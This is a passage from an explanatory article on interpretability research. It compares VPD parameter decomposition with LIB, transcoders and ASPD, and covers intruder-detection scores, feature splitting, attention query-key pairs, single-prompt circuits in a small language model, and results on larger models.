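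Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a shortcoming but don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Unused circuits in a network with superposition still produce a little interference, and a thorough enough search can combine many of these small effects into a large one. If all those circuits counted as important, the description would be much longer without explaining much more. The team doesn't know how much robustness is enough.

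The number of subcomponents is also relevant to why LIB failed. Unlike LIB, VPD can return more pieces than a matrix has dimensions, but in at least one layer it didn't need to. In layer 1, the second of the four, VPD used 15 subcomponents for the attention query matrix, 48 for the key matrix, 226 for the value matrix, 97 for the output matrix, and 462 for the two MLP matrices together. Each of these matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so an ordinary singular value decomposition could have returned more pieces than VPD did.

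This suggests that LIB's limit on the number of directions wasn't its only problem. Unlike LIB's directions, VPD's subcomponents needn't be perpendicular, and the model uses only a few of them on any one token. But the superposition explanation could still be right, because the activations may carry many features that layer 1 doesn't use, and VPD may have merged or missed mechanisms that the model rarely uses.

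### Meaning and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues had judged LIB's directions by eye. For VPD, the team used a test called intruder detection, in which a language model is given several passages on which a subcomponent is important and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The team compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP with sparsely active features, while features in a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. But it did so only after the team discarded every case in which a subcomponent's importance was below 0.1. They defend this cutoff on the grounds that it raises the loss only from 2.94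 to 2.95.

Intruder detection is also an easier test than the LIB team's, which required explaining a direction's middle and negative values too. It only requires the passages on which a subcomponent matters to have something recognisable in common. One subcomponent in the main parameter decomposition example is important on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

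VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting, in which a method given more features tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. Instead of a feature for commas, a larger transcoder might learn one for commas in dates and another for commas in lists. When trained with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counting those active at least once per million tokens). The transcoders used nearly all their available features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

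The rule about removal explains the difference. Suppose VPD split one mechanism into ten narrow copies, each strong enough to do the job alone on its own kind of input. On any input, nine of the copies would count as unimportant, so the model would have to work just as well with all nine switched on, but the combined effect of the ten copies would then be far too large. Transcoder training doesn't impose this requirement.

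The team also measured how much the loss rose when each method replaced all four MLPs. VPD raised the loss less than both kinds of transcoder for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods on the same objectives, although VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

### Which queries go with which keys

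In attention, each position in the text produces a list of numbers called a query, and each position it can look back to produces one called a key. The better a query matches a key, the more attention the later position pays to the earlier one. VPD splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces $u_c v_c^{\top}$, so the score in any one attention head between a query at position t and a key at position s is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

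$$Z_{ts}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^{\top}R_{t-s}\,u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s).$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the activations at the two positions, $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance, so researchers can calculate it once for all texts. It is exact for the subcomponents, unlike the gradient estimates that LIB used for attention, but it leaves out the softmax that turns the scores into attention.

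Layer 1 uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to look through. Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "becomes", which link a subject to a description. It is important mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and usually not when it follows "he" or "they". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to strong interactions with two key subcomponents. Key subcomponent 218 responds to "it", and 485 responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The pairs therefore detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems".

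The detector makes mistakes. For example, a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these pairs is the size of each interaction and the texts on which it occurs.

The team also tested the causal effect of another pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference. Attention to recent tokens is therefore spread over several heads, and studying the heads one at a time would show only parts of it.

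These interactions are easier to read than anything in LIB's graphs for GPT2-small, but the parameter decomposition team didn't measure whether they are sparse. The LIB team had removed the weakest edges to find out how many the model needs, but the parameter decomposition team didn't do the same with pairs. It did report that most attention scores in the layer involve at least one subcomponent that is always active, so a graph of the whole layer would have a few nodes connected to very many others.

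### Circuits for single predictions

The losses, intruder scores and splitting results are averages over a dataset, and the middle factor in the attention formula is the same for every text. Each circuit, however, explains only one prediction on one prompt.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept this prediction likely, even when the others were removed in ways chosen to damage it. They ended up with 150. At 205 per position, about 600 would normally be active over the three words, so the search removed roughly three quarters of them.

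The two strongest pathways in this graph make sense. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position through attention in layer 3. When the team removed the subcomponent at the end of this pathway, the model's top prediction became "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The team didn't try to explain the rest of the graph.

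A search without harmful removals kept only six subcomponents, almost exactly those in the two pathways. With these alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and the six even worked for "The lady lost". But the probability dropped below 0.0005 when the team chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on to do the most damage. This much neater result is misleading because, although the six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, the model also needs others to suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw, since it usually tests a circuit by removing everything else at once.

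The larger graph isn't complete either. Harmful removals still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443.

The second case is bracket closing. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the team found a graph of 158 subcomponents for this prediction. Removing two MLP subcomponents together lowered the probability to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions to other closing symbols, so these two seem to specify which kind of bracket to close. Information about the opening bracket reaches the last position through attention in several layers. Part of what arrives in layer 1 helps trigger a query for opening brackets in layer 2.

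LIB did not find a chain of steps like this in a language model. But it is hard to tell from two case studies whether the model contains separable circuits. The graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. That much overlap is reasonable for two such similar sentences, but a test of separation would also need to compare unrelated tasks. The team also developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, based on which ones tend to be important at the same position. It found one component for opening angle brackets that spans layers 1 and 2, but it can't group parts of a circuit that work at different positions. The team rarely used it and hadn't tuned it carefully.

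In principle, researchers could combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work on both. This holds only to the extent that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination, and the team is unsure whether their decomposition meets that condition well enough.

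Like LIB's graphs, these graphs reduce each interaction to one number estimated from gradients, so they carry the same risk of error when attention saturates. An edge between two subcomponents on either side of an MLP measures how strongly one influences the other on that prompt, but not what the neurons in between compute. The team made a preliminary study of these nonlinear interactions and found signs that they are simpler than in the worst case, although nothing in the training directly rewards this. They describe the result as far from definitive.

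### An edit by hand

A researcher who understands a subcomponent should be able to predict the effect of changing it. The team found six subcomponents in layer 2 that are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and hardly anywhere else. They replaced the output direction of one of them with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

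They compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to the same matrix, trained to produce the same behaviour with as few side effects as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the dataset more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents only for them, and they call the example cherry-picked. The comparison also doesn't show what training could do without VPD, since the team used the emoticon subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. Still, the edit is better evidence of understanding than a label would be, because the researchers correctly predicted its effect.

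### Whether the results hold on larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from VPD's developers and from one model they trained themselves. They did not run LIB or PCA on this model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over LIB comes from the method. The model has a third as many layers as GPT2-small, and LIB might also have done better on it. A direct comparison is feasible because the team has released its code. Researchers could compute the LIB basis for the same four layers, run the same intruder test on its directions, and count how many edges each description needs to reach the same loss.

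*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides some outside evidence. It trained VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models, and it proposes a rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). The table gives the intruder scores it reports, where guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT2-small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
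| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On GPT2-small, VPD with the cutoff of 0.1 performs about as well as the transcoder, which agrees with the Goodfire team's result. On the two larger models, it performs only about as well as guessing. Cao and colleagues also deleted the components that seemed to affect a chosen activation feature most. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as well targeted as deletions of random components, while VPD's were no better than random. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature.

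These results are a reason to doubt that VPD already works at scale, but they don't show that it can't. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, and noticed that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Adjusting the penalty automatically didn't help much. They also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas the original VPD paper decomposed all 24 matrices of its model together. The deletion test measures success by features from a sparse autoencoder, so it may favour a method that builds its components around such features.

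### Bringing activations back

ASPD starts from the observation that the same weights can be split in many ways. Suppose a matrix copies both coordinates of its input unchanged. We can write it as the sum of two pieces that each copy one coordinate, or of two pieces that each copy the part of the input along one diagonal. We can't choose between these splits from the weights alone, but the first needs only one piece at a time if every input lies along an axis, and the second does if every input lies along a diagonal.

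Cao and colleagues therefore learn features and weight components together. An encoder turns the activations into a list of features, about 32 of which are active on each token. Each feature switches one rank-one component on or off. They train the features to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reproduce the matrix's output.

Their argument is less damaging to VPD than it seems, because VPD also uses activations, from which an auxiliary network estimates importance. In the example above, VPD's penalties would also favour the split that needs one piece at a time. But VPD lacks a training signal at the matrix itself. It learns mainly from the model's final predictions, which in a deep model are many layers away.

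When Cao and colleagues added a local signal to VPD, along with an automatic adjustment of the sparsity penalty, VPD's intruder score with the 0.1 cutoff rose from 0.22 to 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.26 to 0.34 on Qwen-3-8B. On GPT2-small it fell from 0.53 to 0.41. A local signal therefore seems to help in the larger models, but VPD still scores lower than ASPD.

In return, ASPD gives up two requirements: that the components add up to the original weights, and that the unused ones be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added a version of the second requirement to transcoders, the intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT2-small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. They left it out of ASPD, although they agree that it should discourage feature splitting. But without it, a small set of readable components can look like a full explanation when it isn't, as the six subcomponents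 for "her" did.

They also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT2-small, using 442,368 components, of which about 2,300 (32 per matrix) are active on each token. They used it to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out in 2022 which attention heads are involved. ASPD found components that matched the known roles of these heads, and removing one query-key pair eliminated the expected attention pattern in one head. But some components were too general. One responded to any token that follows a name, although the explanation required a component for the token after "John", and they found no component specific to "Mary". Like the circuits from VPD, this explanation covers one prompt.

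Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is itself a kind of parameter decomposition, since each of its features reads one direction of the activations and writes another, as a rank-one piece of a weight matrix does. LIB's failure is therefore not a reason for researchers to abandon activations. However, ASPD's features have to reconstruct the activations, so they may still pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. VPD's removal rule guards against this, but so far VPD has produced readable parts only in small models.
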